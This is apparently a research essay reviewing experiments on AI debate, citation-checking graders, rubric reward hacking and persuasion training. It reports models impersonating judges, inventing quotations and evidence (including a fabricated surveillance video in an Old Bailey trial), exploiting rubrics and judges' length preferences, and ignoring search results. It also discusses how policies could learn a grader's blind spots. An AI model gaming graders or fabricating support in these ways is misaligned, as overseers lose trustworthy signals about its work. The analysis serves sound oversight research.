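An opponent has less to add when the judge can already see the evidence. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested AI judges on mathematics, coding, logic and other tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that when the debaters had no extra information, judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered directly. In the experiments with stories, by contrast, the opponent could reveal a passage the judge had never seen.

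An opponent can help a judge who might overlook a flaw, even when everything is visible. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve coding and logic problems and another critique the solutions. Unlike in the earlier experiments, neither model had to defend an answer it had judged wrong. In three of five pairings of models, judges reached significantly better verdicts when they heard from the critic as well as the solver, and the share of wrong solutions they approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

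For critiques to help, the critic had to be better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge had to check the critic's claims. In the two pairings with no benefit, critic and judge were about equally good at recognising wrong solutions. Judges also checked solutions much less often once they could read a critique, and tended to treat the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself. A single critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

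For cited answers, this suggests that an opponent should quote the contrary passage and let the judge compare it with the policy's evidence, because a bare accusation of cherry-picking gives the judge little to check. But exact quotations are not enough if the judge cannot recognise a misleading interpretation. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that even when a debate establishes the right claim, the framing of truthful evidence can still steer the judge's interpretation.

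Experiments by Carro and colleagues show how much the benefit of debate depends on the judge. They asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, then showed them short arguments by two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Debate helped people correct mistaken beliefs, raising accuracy from 41% to 58%, but they still chose the wrong answer 42% of the time. With a single advocate, accuracy did not change significantly, going from 51% to 49%.

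AI judges had mixed results in the same study. Without instructions to adopt a prior belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4b's fell from 72% to 48%. Competing arguments can therefore make a judge less accurate than no arguments. The smaller model probably assessed the arguments poorly, though the experiment did not isolate the cause.

The most recent of these debate-training experiments comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems and to critique its own solutions. A weaker AI judge decided whether each answer was right. The model earned reward as solver when the judge accepted the answer, and as critic when the judge rejected it.

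Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge by impersonating it in solutions, and accuracy fell while reward rose. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when an automatic checker supplied the reward. More importantly, accuracy with the critic did not collapse as training continued, so developers had less need to time the stopping point carefully.

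This success required a limit on the length of critiques. In early trials without one, critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but may also have kept critics from explaining subtle errors. The reward influenced critics more than their instructions did, and even those told to confirm correct solutions learned to argue against them.

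When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by disabling its reasoning and shortening its response, critics often invented quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy almost to the level the stronger judge had reached without a reply. For cited evidence, software could reject invented quotations, as it did in the experiments with stories. It is harder to judge whether a genuine quotation is representative than whether a mathematical answer is right, so the gains from a reply may not carry over to disputes about cherry-picking.

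## When an AI grader opens the sources

In an earlier example, a check took $1 of a human rater's time and was worth only 20 cents, so the rater did not check. If software can open a source and compare it with the claim for two cents, a developer can afford to check every answer. The premise that raters check only some of the time is then false, and approval depends only on v, the chance that the evidence survives a check. In the persuasion model, a perfect check at that price would keep unsound answers to at most 1% of approvals.

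Whether opening the sources defeats the argument depends on what the grader checks. If it confirms only that a page contains the quoted words, the striking trial and the dry review about standing desks still get the same score.

### Four checks

An AI grader can check a cited claim in four ways, each of which leaves something open:

| Check | What it rules out | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
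| The source exists | Invented references and dead links | A real page about something else |
| The quotation is exact | Invented or altered wording | A real sentence that is irrelevant or misleading out of context |
| The passage supports the claim | Passages that do not back the claim | A relevant passage that other evidence contradicts |
| The claim survives a search for contrary evidence | Claims that the evidence found contradicts | Claims whose contrary evidence the search misses |

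Ordinary software can do most of the checking of links and wording, but it misses a common error, a citation that leads to a real but wrong paper. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, examined 4,863 citations that AI agents gave when answering open biomedical questions. Only 0.7% did not lead to a real paper. Of the rest, an AI judge found that 15.9% led to the wrong paper, while a judge from a different model family put the figure at 10.6%. One model cited a real eye study as evidence for the effectiveness of a COVID-19 vaccine, though the study never mentioned vaccines.

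A support check would catch that error, but it would pass an exact quotation from a study that others failed to replicate, an example Menick and colleagues give. The grader would find the failed replications only by searching for contrary evidence.

A support check can favour the weaker evidence. A strict grader may rate the small trial as fully supporting the claim about standing desks, and the hedged review as supporting only a weaker claim. If answers citing the trial pass 98% of the time and those citing the review pass 85%, training will favour the trial even though the grader checks every answer. The policy could avoid this by making a more cautious claim, but only if the rest of the reward does not penalize caution.

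Other graders are lenient. The citation-precision prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains research agents, tells the grader to accept a snippet if it supports "some key points" of a statement, so a quotation could pass without supporting the most important part. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes that agents link every key claim to specific evidence and keep contradictions visible, in a form easy enough to check routinely. Such a record would help a grader look for contrary evidence if the agent had found and recorded any.

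### How accurately AI graders judge support

Several studies have compared AI judgments of support with human or other trusted labels. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, used Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning to check claims against web pages. The model matched the human label in 98 of 100 cases, or 95.6% accuracy after adjusting for how common each label was. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), which grades citations in Chinese legal reports for existence, fidelity and applicability, reports an agreement score of 0.82 with an expert, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

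HallOumi, a smaller model built for this task, was less accurate. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, it agreed with people on 81 of 100 statements about health. It was usually too strict when it disagreed, since in 16 of the 19 cases it rejected a statement that people considered supported.

Models score lower on harder tests. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini, on a set in which, by design, only 18.4% of the claims had support. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, with no statistically clear winner. F1 combines precision (the share of passed claims that had support) with recall (the share of supported claims that passed). Newer models may do better.

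Suppose a grader has 75% precision and 75% recall on this set. Out of 1,000 claims, it passes 138 of the 184 supported ones and 46 of the 816 unsupported ones, or 5.6%. If a policy generates 20 unsupported claims and the grader's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is more than two thirds. So a grader that is accurate enough for an audit may still be too unreliable to use as an optimization target.

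Because AI judges disagree, *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) measures their errors against trusted labels instead of looking for a single better judge. These measurements help correct an overall estimate of support, but the developer can't tell from them which individual approvals were wrong.

### How often current answers lack support

Two audits of Google's AI Overviews in 2026 got very different results. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April, split the overviews into 98,020 claims, and compared each claim with the pages its overview cited. They found that 11.0% of the claims lacked consistent support. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed about 1.4%. The researchers could not read social media and video pages. If those pages supported every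 claim they could have, the 11.0% figure would fall to about 5.3%.

*Does the Citation Matter?* examined answers to medical questions in September. After correcting for HallOumi's errors, it estimates that a cited page supported 56.7% (margin of error 45% to 69%) of the cited statements it could check. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all statements.

Xu and colleagues found consistent support for 94.8% of claims about health, so the subject alone does not explain the gap. Their searches were shorter and simpler than the medical audit's questions. They also split answers into single facts and accepted support from any page the overview cited, while the audit judged whole statements and counted only the pages attached to each one. Readers therefore need to know how a study judged support to interpret its figure for "supported" claims.

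Research agents also vary in how often the pages they cite support their claims. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes earlier measurements of 78% of citations for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search.

The source checks in all these audits test only support, so they do not measure cherry-picking. The medical audit also compared support with a broader standard, physicians' lists of what each answer should contain. Overviews with better-supported statements scored no higher for accuracy and completeness, and overviews without citations scored about the same as those with them (40.4% compared with 39.2%). Missing content, which a support check would not detect, accounted for 89% of the accuracy points lost.

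The researchers suggest, as one explanation, that the model writes an answer first and then looks for pages that agree with it. The findings are correlations among existing answers, so they do not establish what would happen if developers trained models to give better-supported answers. But they make it doubtful that better citations would automatically bring better answers.

### Proof-of-Use

A research agent may run searches and then ignore the results. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this tool-call hacking in *Proof-of-Use*. It can arise when training rewards only a valid format and a correct final answer, because an agent can earn that reward by answering from memory without using its search results.

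The team found signs of it in DeepResearcher, an earlier research agent. When they retrained the agent with more tools, 94.6% of its calls were web searches and 3.2% opened pages. When they replaced search results with the single word "content", DeepResearcher often continued as if the search had returned the needed information.

Proof-of-Use gives every retrieved item an ID. After each search, the agent must state whether the results helped and list the IDs it is relying on. Its reward is the average of three parts:

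- **Citation.** A step earns +1 if its format is valid, it cites evidence exactly when the agent says the results helped, and every cited ID exists. Otherwise it earns −1.
- **Evidence sensitivity.** The software changes the evidence and measures how the agent's probability of calling it helpful changes. If the agent had called it helpful, the software replaces the cited text with unrelated text. A fall from 0.9 to 0.3 then earns 0.6. If the agent had called the results unhelpful, the software inserts a relevant-looking passage written by a language model, and a rise in the probability earns reward.
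- **Answer support.** An AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, scores how well the cited evidence supports the final answer, from 0 to 1. As the agent's answers improve, training shifts the weight from this score to whether the answer matches the known correct one.

An invalid format earns −1 overall.

The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on two sets of questions and tested it on seven. An AI judge scored it above every rival agent on all seven. It scored 67.2 on HotpotQA, one of the training sets, and 78.0 on the other, while the retrained DeepResearcher scored 61.7 and 67.4. On a stricter measure, word overlap with the correct answer, it scored slightly below the best rival on three of the seven.

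It was also less affected by distractions. When the team added an irrelevant tool to a biomedical test, its score fell from 45.6 to 43.9, while DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9 to 31.8. Without the answer-support reward, training became unstable and often collapsed.

The comparison is confounded because the Proof-of-Use model first learned from GPT-5 demonstrations, whereas the team trained the DeepResearcher baseline from scratch. Training on the demonstrations alone produced a score of only 45.5 on HotpotQA, so they cannot account for the whole gain, but they may have made the later training more effective.

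Ma and colleagues do not reward a search for contrary evidence, which is the more important limit for the argument about persuasive evidence. A policy that looked for favourable trials, relied on them, and gave the answer they supported could do well on all three parts of the reward. The inserted passages need not be true, so the sensitivity reward may even teach an agent to accept plausible evidence too readily. The known correct answer provides some protection, because a wrong conclusion loses reward even if its citations support it, but many questions people ask a research agent have no answer key.

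### How policies exploit rubrics

When there is no answer key, developers often have an AI grader apply a rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this can fail. The grader may apply the rubric wrongly, or the rubric may omit something important.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria the policy had just started to earn credit for and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected.

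| Grader and subject | Share of new credit the panel rejected |
|---|---|
| Weaker, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weaker, science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Stronger, medicine | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Stronger, science | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The weaker grader made about seven times as many of these errors, but both graders made similar kinds. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion, such as when a rubric asks for an effect's size and the number of participants and the answer gives only one. In 35%, the grader credited something the answer had not stated. The rest were loose matches, such as an answer on the right topic that did not make the required point.

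A stronger grader did not solve the second problem. After a model was trained on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the panel preferred its answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 1.10 lower for relevance. The panel also consists of AI models, so it could share some errors with the graders.

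Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the contents of the rubrics explain the difference. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. A criterion such as "cites a relevant trial" is easy to write, but to penalize the omission of a failed replication, the rubric's writer or the grader has to know that the replication exists.

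Rubrics can do better when their writers know what is uncertain. Jeong's example is a question about treating Alzheimer's disease by targeting the brain's waste-clearance system. The checklist requires an answer to acknowledge that no such treatment has entered an Alzheimer's trial, and to avoid calling any of them proven. An answer that relied only on a favourable mouse study would not earn full marks.

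Researchers are also trying to detect and prevent exploitation. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a grader known biases so that they could identify when a policy began to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random subset of criteria at each training step, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts.

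Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that can be measured without a panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood closely followed the panel's rubric score and stopped improving at about the same time. A developer could use it to decide when to stop training against a weak grader, but it would not reveal what the rubric left out.

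### Rubrics based on real outcomes

A developer can also improve a rubric by comparing its verdicts with what happened. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) did this with RubricForge, a method described in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*. They used records of AI agents handling customer-service requests, where a database showed whether each agent had completed the task.

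A 7-billion-parameter judge graded the records with a general rubric. The researchers then gave it the cases it had misjudged, along with their true outcomes, and it revised the rubric to describe visible signs of success or failure. After repeated revisions, the researchers chose the rubric whose grades best matched a separate set of outcomes and tested it, unchanged, on 62 new records.

The judge passed 9 of the 52 failed attempts under the general rubric and 6 under the revised one, a reduction of one third that Quinn and colleagues describe as roughly half. In one of the three cases caught only under the revised rubric, an agent reported a successful booking even though the booking tool had returned a payment error. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the judge recognized only 2 of the 10 successful attempts under either rubric.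 On a shopping task, false passes fell only from 23 to 22 out of 47.

The study therefore offers modest evidence that real outcomes can make a grader stricter. The researchers did not train a policy against the revised rubric, so it is unknown whether the improvement would last under optimization.

### When grounding makes a better grader

A fixed grader is still a proxy even if it opens every source, because its mistakes stay the same while training keeps changing the policy. Sources and outcomes improve the proxy when they give the grader information that the policy did not select.

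Unlike GopherCite's raters, a grader that opens the whole page can notice a qualification in the next sentence, and one that runs its own search can find a study that the policy left out. Labels help in a similar way, but only if the people who made them checked the quotations and also looked for contrary evidence. If they checked only the quotations, a method like RubricForge would learn to recognize exact quotations rather than verified support.

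Even an unreliable search for contrary evidence could change which of two passages training favours. Suppose the trial and the review about standing desks both pass the other checks 95% of the time. The grader finds strong evidence against the trial's result half the time, and raises a mistaken objection to the review's more cautious finding 10% of the time. If it rejects a passage whenever it finds an objection, it approves the trial 47.5% of the time and the review 85.5%.

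Citing a different small trial might not help the policy, because the same contrary evidence might count against that one too. The policy could instead narrow its claim to a group of people or a type of desk that larger studies had not covered. It might also learn which subjects the grader searches badly. Those weaknesses would be easier to exploit if the grader and the policy used the same search engine, since both would miss the same pages.

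Searching for contrary evidence also costs more than checking a cited page. Suppose a support check costs 1 cent per citation and a search costs 20 cents per answer. For 100,000 training answers with eight citations each, support checks would cost $8,000 and searches another $20,000. A developer could run searches for a random tenth of the answers for $2,000 and use the results to update the grader as the policy changes.

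## Experiments that trained models to win approval or belief

Most of the experiments so far tested one part of the argument, such as whether citations raise trust or whether graders misapply rubrics. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to test most of it at once. They trained language models on signals that resembled human approval, showed the models' outputs to people who had little time to check them, and compared what those people approved with what was correct.

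### Approval without correctness

The study had a reading task and a programming task. The reading questions came from QuALITY, a test with passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments). For each question, the model chose between the right answer and the most popular wrong one, then argued in writing for its choice and could quote the passage. In the programming task, it wrote programs to solve problems from the APPS collection. Each problem had an average of 34 tests, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

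The researchers used three kinds of reward. Two were reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, given without a time limit, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. In the programming task, a program earned reward if it passed the two easiest tests. This rule imitated the students in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program they judged.

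After training, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program. The readers could see the passage, but three minutes is enough to read only about a fifth of it at an ordinary speed. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, so they had a reason to check as much as they could.

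| | Reading, reward model trained on similar arguments | Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters approved | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. A coin toss would be wrong half the time, so the readers in the first column ended up doing worse than chance.

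Readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so the raters did not become lazier. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the raters, depending on the task and reward, which a few gullible people cannot explain.

The raters' comments help explain why they made more mistakes. On the reading task, the models invented or cherry-picked evidence both before and after training, but before training the evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. In one case, a trained model chose the wrong answer to a question about academic journals and supported it with invented economic statistics. The rater found the statistics convincing and approved the answer.

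The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions. One of its programs passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the first test the rater tried. The approval formula predicts this kind of change, because making work harder to check raises approval when the work looks better than it is.

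For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. These models became more accurate, and raters' approval of their wrong outputs rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. On the reading task, these models' arguments were often unconvincing and left raters unsure. This suggests that the models learned to be convincing when wrong because of the imperfect rewards, not because of reinforcement learning itself.

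### The passage that the reward model never saw

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code for these experiments and found two problems with the reading task. During training, the policy received only the first 482 tokens of each passage, about a tenth of the average length. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but no part of the passage.

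The critics asked GPT-4o to compare the full passages with the shortened ones, and it judged that 86% to 89% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to choose an answer. A policy that answered the remaining questions correctly and guessed at random on the others would be right about 56% of the time. Training therefore had little room to improve correctness, whatever reward it used.

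Chandna and colleagues used the original code to reproduce the pattern in the reading task, where reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. They also found that the trained policy gave the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of questions.

They then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. This required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 as the policy, because Llama 2 could not process enough text. They also had the policy reason before answering, and instructed the reward model to rely only on quotations that matched the passage exactly. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during training.

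In another run, the critics removed the passage from the reward model's input and again shortened it for the policy, but kept their other changes. The policy learned little, and its accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as reward rose. The missing text therefore cannot by itself explain the original pattern, and the older model, the original prompts or both must also have contributed. Chandna and colleagues attribute the pattern entirely to the missing information, but this run does not support so strong a conclusion.

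The replication also covered only the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward model and did not include human raters, so it is unknown whether people would have approved more of the retrained model's wrong answers. The critics did not retrain the programming model, but they found that its training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading behaviour, but think these flaws exaggerated the effect.

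In a reply that accompanied the December 2025 version of the critique, Wen and colleagues defended using a reward model without the passage. They argued that this represents real raters, who do not have time to read a long article for every answer, and compared it to debate experiments in which the judges could not read the story. They also pointed out that much training software shortens long inputs, and that they had never told the models to deceive anyone or directly rewarded them for doing so.

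The comparison with debate is weak because judges in the debate experiments could see which quotations were exact, and many also heard from an opponent. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward models' inputs, which do not include the passage, but the main text presents the procedure as standard training and does not discuss the omission.

### What a reward model can learn without the source

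A reward model can score answers without using their sources, even when the people who supplied its training data checked those sources carefully.

Suppose half the arguments in the training data contain genuine quotations and half contain invented ones, and both kinds look equally convincing. Careful raters approve of 90% of the arguments with genuine quotations and 10% of those with invented ones. A reward model that is not given the passage cannot distinguish the two kinds, so it predicts 50% approval for both. In the approval formula, the raters' q is close to 1, but the policy receives rewards as if q were zero.

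The reading experiment therefore tested a reward that involved no checking. Real systems can include partial checking. For example, GopherCite's reward model also had no access to the document surrounding a quotation, but the software blocked invented quotations.

The policy in the reading experiment also had very little genuine evidence to choose from, although the argument assumes it has a choice. If the policy cannot see the relevant part of the story, it can raise approval only by writing more persuasively or inventing support. A research agent would be in a similar position if its search found nothing useful and it received a higher reward for answering confidently than for admitting failure.

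The replication tested conditions much less favourable to persuasive evidence, because its reward model could read the whole passage, which contained the answer. The policy learned to answer correctly, which fitted the approval formula, since the formula favours sound answers once checks are frequent enough. But the critics measured whether the chosen answer was right, and a right answer can still come with a misleading quotation.

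Wen and colleagues are correct that raters often lack the time to read sources. But the raters with three minutes judged correctly roughly 57% to 59% of the time before training, better than chance, so some of them probably found useful information in the passage. Neither study trained a policy on a reward based on checking sources only some of the time, so these experiments cannot show how much checking is needed to reach the threshold the argument predicts.

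### Training a prosecutor

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to act as prosecutors, using a reward that did not depend on correctness. The models argued 1,121 historical trials from the Old Bailey in London, taken from the collection that Cheng, Shen and colleagues had used to simulate a court.

For each trial, the prosecutor received a fixed list of evidence and had three rounds to argue for conviction. A larger language model played the judge and reported its belief that the defendant was guilty after each round. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was

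reward = final belief in guilt − starting belief in guilt

A neutral judge started at 50%. A "stubborn" judge started at 10% and had instructions to discount weak arguments.

The researchers could identify invented evidence by comparing each witness, object or date in an argument with the fixed list. The judge never saw the list, so it could not make this comparison. The researchers warned the judge that the prosecutor might hold evidence back, but told it that all the evidence the prosecutor did reveal was true. They also told the prosecutor to be honest, though nothing in the reward enforced this.

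On 100 held-out trials, the average change in the stubborn judge's belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for an 8-billion-parameter one. The judge started at 10%, so its average final belief was about 96%. It could have stayed below 50% in at most 8 of the 100 trials, however weak the cases were.

The models also became much less honest. With the stubborn judge, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six, and nearly every trial contained at least one, compared with 73% of trials with a neutral judge. Misrepresentation (distorting an item that is on the list) also increased sharply, as did what Wei and colleagues call belief coercion, such as telling the judge how confident to be.

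One case concerned two men accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained prosecutor invented a handwritten note. It also invented a surveillance video from a public house, although all the trials took place before 1914, and claimed that the bag was in a room that only one of the defendants could enter. According to the actual evidence, the key was on the outside of the door and the other defendant's wife had carried the bag.

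An AI model counted these strategies, and human reviewers agreed with 95% of its labels for 30 trials. Fabrication also increased when the trained models played a house seller or a nutritionist, roles that were not in their training.

The researchers analysed 8,800 arguments, controlling for differences between cases, models and prompts. Misrepresentation, belief coercion and fabrication were among the strategies most strongly correlated with a higher final belief in guilt, but the legitimate strategies of logical argument and anchoring (using an early piece of information as a reference point) were also correlated with it. Honest and dishonest arguments earned the same reward for the same change in belief. Fabrication may have been easier to learn, because an invented witness can fit any case, while a good logical argument depends on the available facts.

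The study did not measure cherry-picking. The prosecutor's instructions were to reveal whatever evidence would most increase the chance of conviction, and the 11 strategies the researchers classed as misaligned did not include leaving out evidence for the defence. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a reward for persuasion can increase fabrication when the judge cannot check, but only indirect evidence about the selection of genuine passages.

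### How rewarding belief differs from rewarding approval

A rater can approve of a cautious answer. Suppose the available studies justify 60% confidence in a claim. A policy could write that the evidence is mixed but leans in favour, cite the studies fairly, and get full approval. If the reward were instead the change in a judge's belief, and the judge started at 50%, the same honest answer would move the judge to 60% and earn only 0.1, while an argument that left the judge 95% confident would earn 0.45.

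The prosecutor had to argue for guilt in every trial, even when the defendant was innocent. In approval training, the policy can instead choose the answer that is easiest to support convincingly, which may be the true one.

Rewarding approval also differs from rewarding a change in belief, because a policy can earn approval from a fully rational rater by showing good evidence for sound answers. According to the theory of Bayesian persuasion, evidence cannot change the average belief of a rational judge who starts with an accurate belief and knows how the prosecutor selects evidence, so the average reward would be zero whatever the prosecutor did. An average change of 0.86 must therefore come from the judge's mistakes, from a 10% starting belief that was too low for these defendants, or from both.

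Rewarding a model for changing beliefs therefore gives it a stronger incentive to mislead than rewarding it for winning approval. The sixfold rise in fabrication is a poor estimate of the effect of training a model on raters' approval of its citations, especially if those raters sometimes opened the sources.

Researchers besides Cheng and You have trained models with similar rewards. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a method that measures the listener's belief during the conversation and rewards the persuader for changing it. Models trained this way were more persuasive than models rewarded only at the end, even with listeners they had not trained against. They also learned to find out what a listener thought before trying to change it. A policy that learned to do this with raters could adapt its evidence to each of them.

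### Whether the models recognised their own inventions

Wei and colleagues tested whether a model that fabricates evidence knows it is doing so or has lost track of what is on the list. They collected invented claims from the start, middle and end of training, then asked the models from each of these stages whether the claims were facts about the case.

Models from later in training accepted more of the same invented claims as true. Inventions from later stages were easier to recognise, so greater subtlety does not explain the change. The models also made more mistakes when they answered as prosecutor partway through a trial than when they assessed the claim separately. At least some of the fabrication therefore seems to have come from failing to recognise false claims.

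Extra training taught the models to identify fabricated claims almost perfectly, but they used about as many misaligned strategies as before. A developer therefore cannot conclude that a policy will cite evidence honestly just because it can spot unsupported claims when asked.

### What penalties achieved

The researchers also tried to prevent dishonest persuasion directly. They gave the models definitions of the permitted and forbidden strategies, and trained some of them on 614 honest arguments by GPT-5.4-mini. Then they reduced the reward by 0.3 for each kind of misaligned strategy that appeared in a trial. The table gives their reported reductions in misaligned strategies per trial.

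| Method | Model with 4 billion parameters | Model with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions, before reinforcement learning | 6.2% | 13.8% |
| Definitions and honest examples, before reinforcement learning | 45.1% | 16.4% |
| Definitions and penalties, after 200 training steps | 56.7% | 55.3% |
| Definitions, honest examples and penalties, after 200 training steps | 72.1% | 60.5% |

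Without penalties, definitions and examples lost most of their benefit as reinforcement learning continued. Some models identified the forbidden strategies in their reasoning and then used them anyway.

Penalties limited how persuasive the models became. With definitions and penalties, the change in the judge's belief grew by 26% to 27% during training, or by 31% and 48.5% for the models that had first learned from honest examples. Without any of these measures, it had grown by 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one, in half as many steps. Much of the extra persuasion in the original experiment may therefore have depended on the misaligned strategies, though the penalties could also have discouraged the models from exploring good arguments.

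The penalties reduced coercion more than they reduced fabrication and misrepresentation, possibly in part because of how the researchers counted strategies. A trial with one invented claim received the same fabrication penalty as a trial with seven, so a model that had already invented one witness received no further penalty for inventing another. Penalizing every false claim would remove this loophole.

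The AI model that looked for misaligned strategies needed the complete list of evidence to apply such penalties, and the judge did not have that list. No such list exists when a policy answers a question from the web, so a grader would have to search for evidence the policy left out.

### Model judges and human readers

The prosecutors learned to persuade another language model, and people may respond differently. Wei and colleagues found similar trade-offs between honesty and persuasion with a different model as the judge, but language models may share weaknesses that people lack. The title of a paper Wei and colleagues cite, *Learning to persuade exposes how easily LLMs abandon correct beliefs* (Bozdag, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026), suggests one such weakness.

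*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) offers direct evidence of this problem. Two kinds of simulated listener that relied on language models changed their beliefs in response to trivial arguments. A persuader that used only such arguments ranked first or second out of six against these listeners, but last against a listener that updated its beliefs with an explicit probability model.

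Models and people also respond to different features of an argument. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgments of persuasion with human outcomes and found only slight agreement. The models gave more weight than people did to relevance and signs of credibility, and less to novelty and emotion. An invented document or an invented named witness looks credible, so fabrication may work better on a model than on a human jury. Even a weakness that only models have is a serious problem for developers who train research agents with AI graders, because those graders supply the reward.

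Experiments with people have found smaller effects. When Hackenburg and colleagues selected two open models' replies for persuasiveness, persuasion rose and accuracy fell, as with the prosecutors, but each by only about two points. The participants were also discussing politics, and many probably already had opinions and some knowledge of the issues.

It is also unclear which stage of training most increases a model's persuasiveness. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate persuasive arguments, which increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations. Further training on preferences between arguments produced no additional increase on average. By contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues found that imitating successful conversations did not significantly increase persuasion, but selection with a reward model did.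 If imitation alone can make a model more persuasive, a model trained on one-sided examples may favour persuasive evidence before raters score any of its answers.

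## Measuring the gap between approval and verified support

Wen and colleagues compared approval with correctness before and after training, but their models had little genuine evidence to choose from. To test the argument on a policy that searches for its own evidence, a developer would have to track both approval and verified support through a real training run. Published studies have each done only part of this.

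### How to run the test

The full test has four steps:

1. Save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, at regular intervals, starting before approval training begins.
2. Set aside several hundred questions that training does not use, and have every checkpoint answer all of them.
3. Collect ordinary ratings of the answers, with the same instructions, time limits and pay that produced the training reward. If an AI grader supplied the reward, use that grader.
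4. Give the same answers to experts who can open every source and search for contrary evidence. Do not tell them which checkpoint wrote an answer or whether raters approved it.

Raters and experts should both see the checkpoints' answers in random order. Otherwise, a gradual change in their standards could look like a change in the policy.

Two numbers summarise the results. The support gap is the approval rate minus the verified-support rate on the same answers. As before, the false approval rate is the share of unsupported answers that raters approve.

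### An example with 400 answers

The table shows invented results for two checkpoints that each answered 400 questions.

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with verified support | 200 (50%) | 208 (52%) |
| Supported answers that raters approved | 180 | 194 |
| Unsupported answers that raters approved | 60 | 106 |
| All approved answers | 240 (60%) | 300 (75%) |
| Support gap | 10 points | 23 points |
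| False approval rate | 60/200 = 30% | 106/192 = 55% |

Raters approve 60 more answers from the late checkpoint, but only 8 more have verified support.

To find the sampling error of the gap, score each answer 1 if raters wrongly approved it, −1 if they wrongly rejected it and 0 if they were right. The gap is the average score, and its standard error is

√((share of wrong verdicts − gap²) / number of answers)

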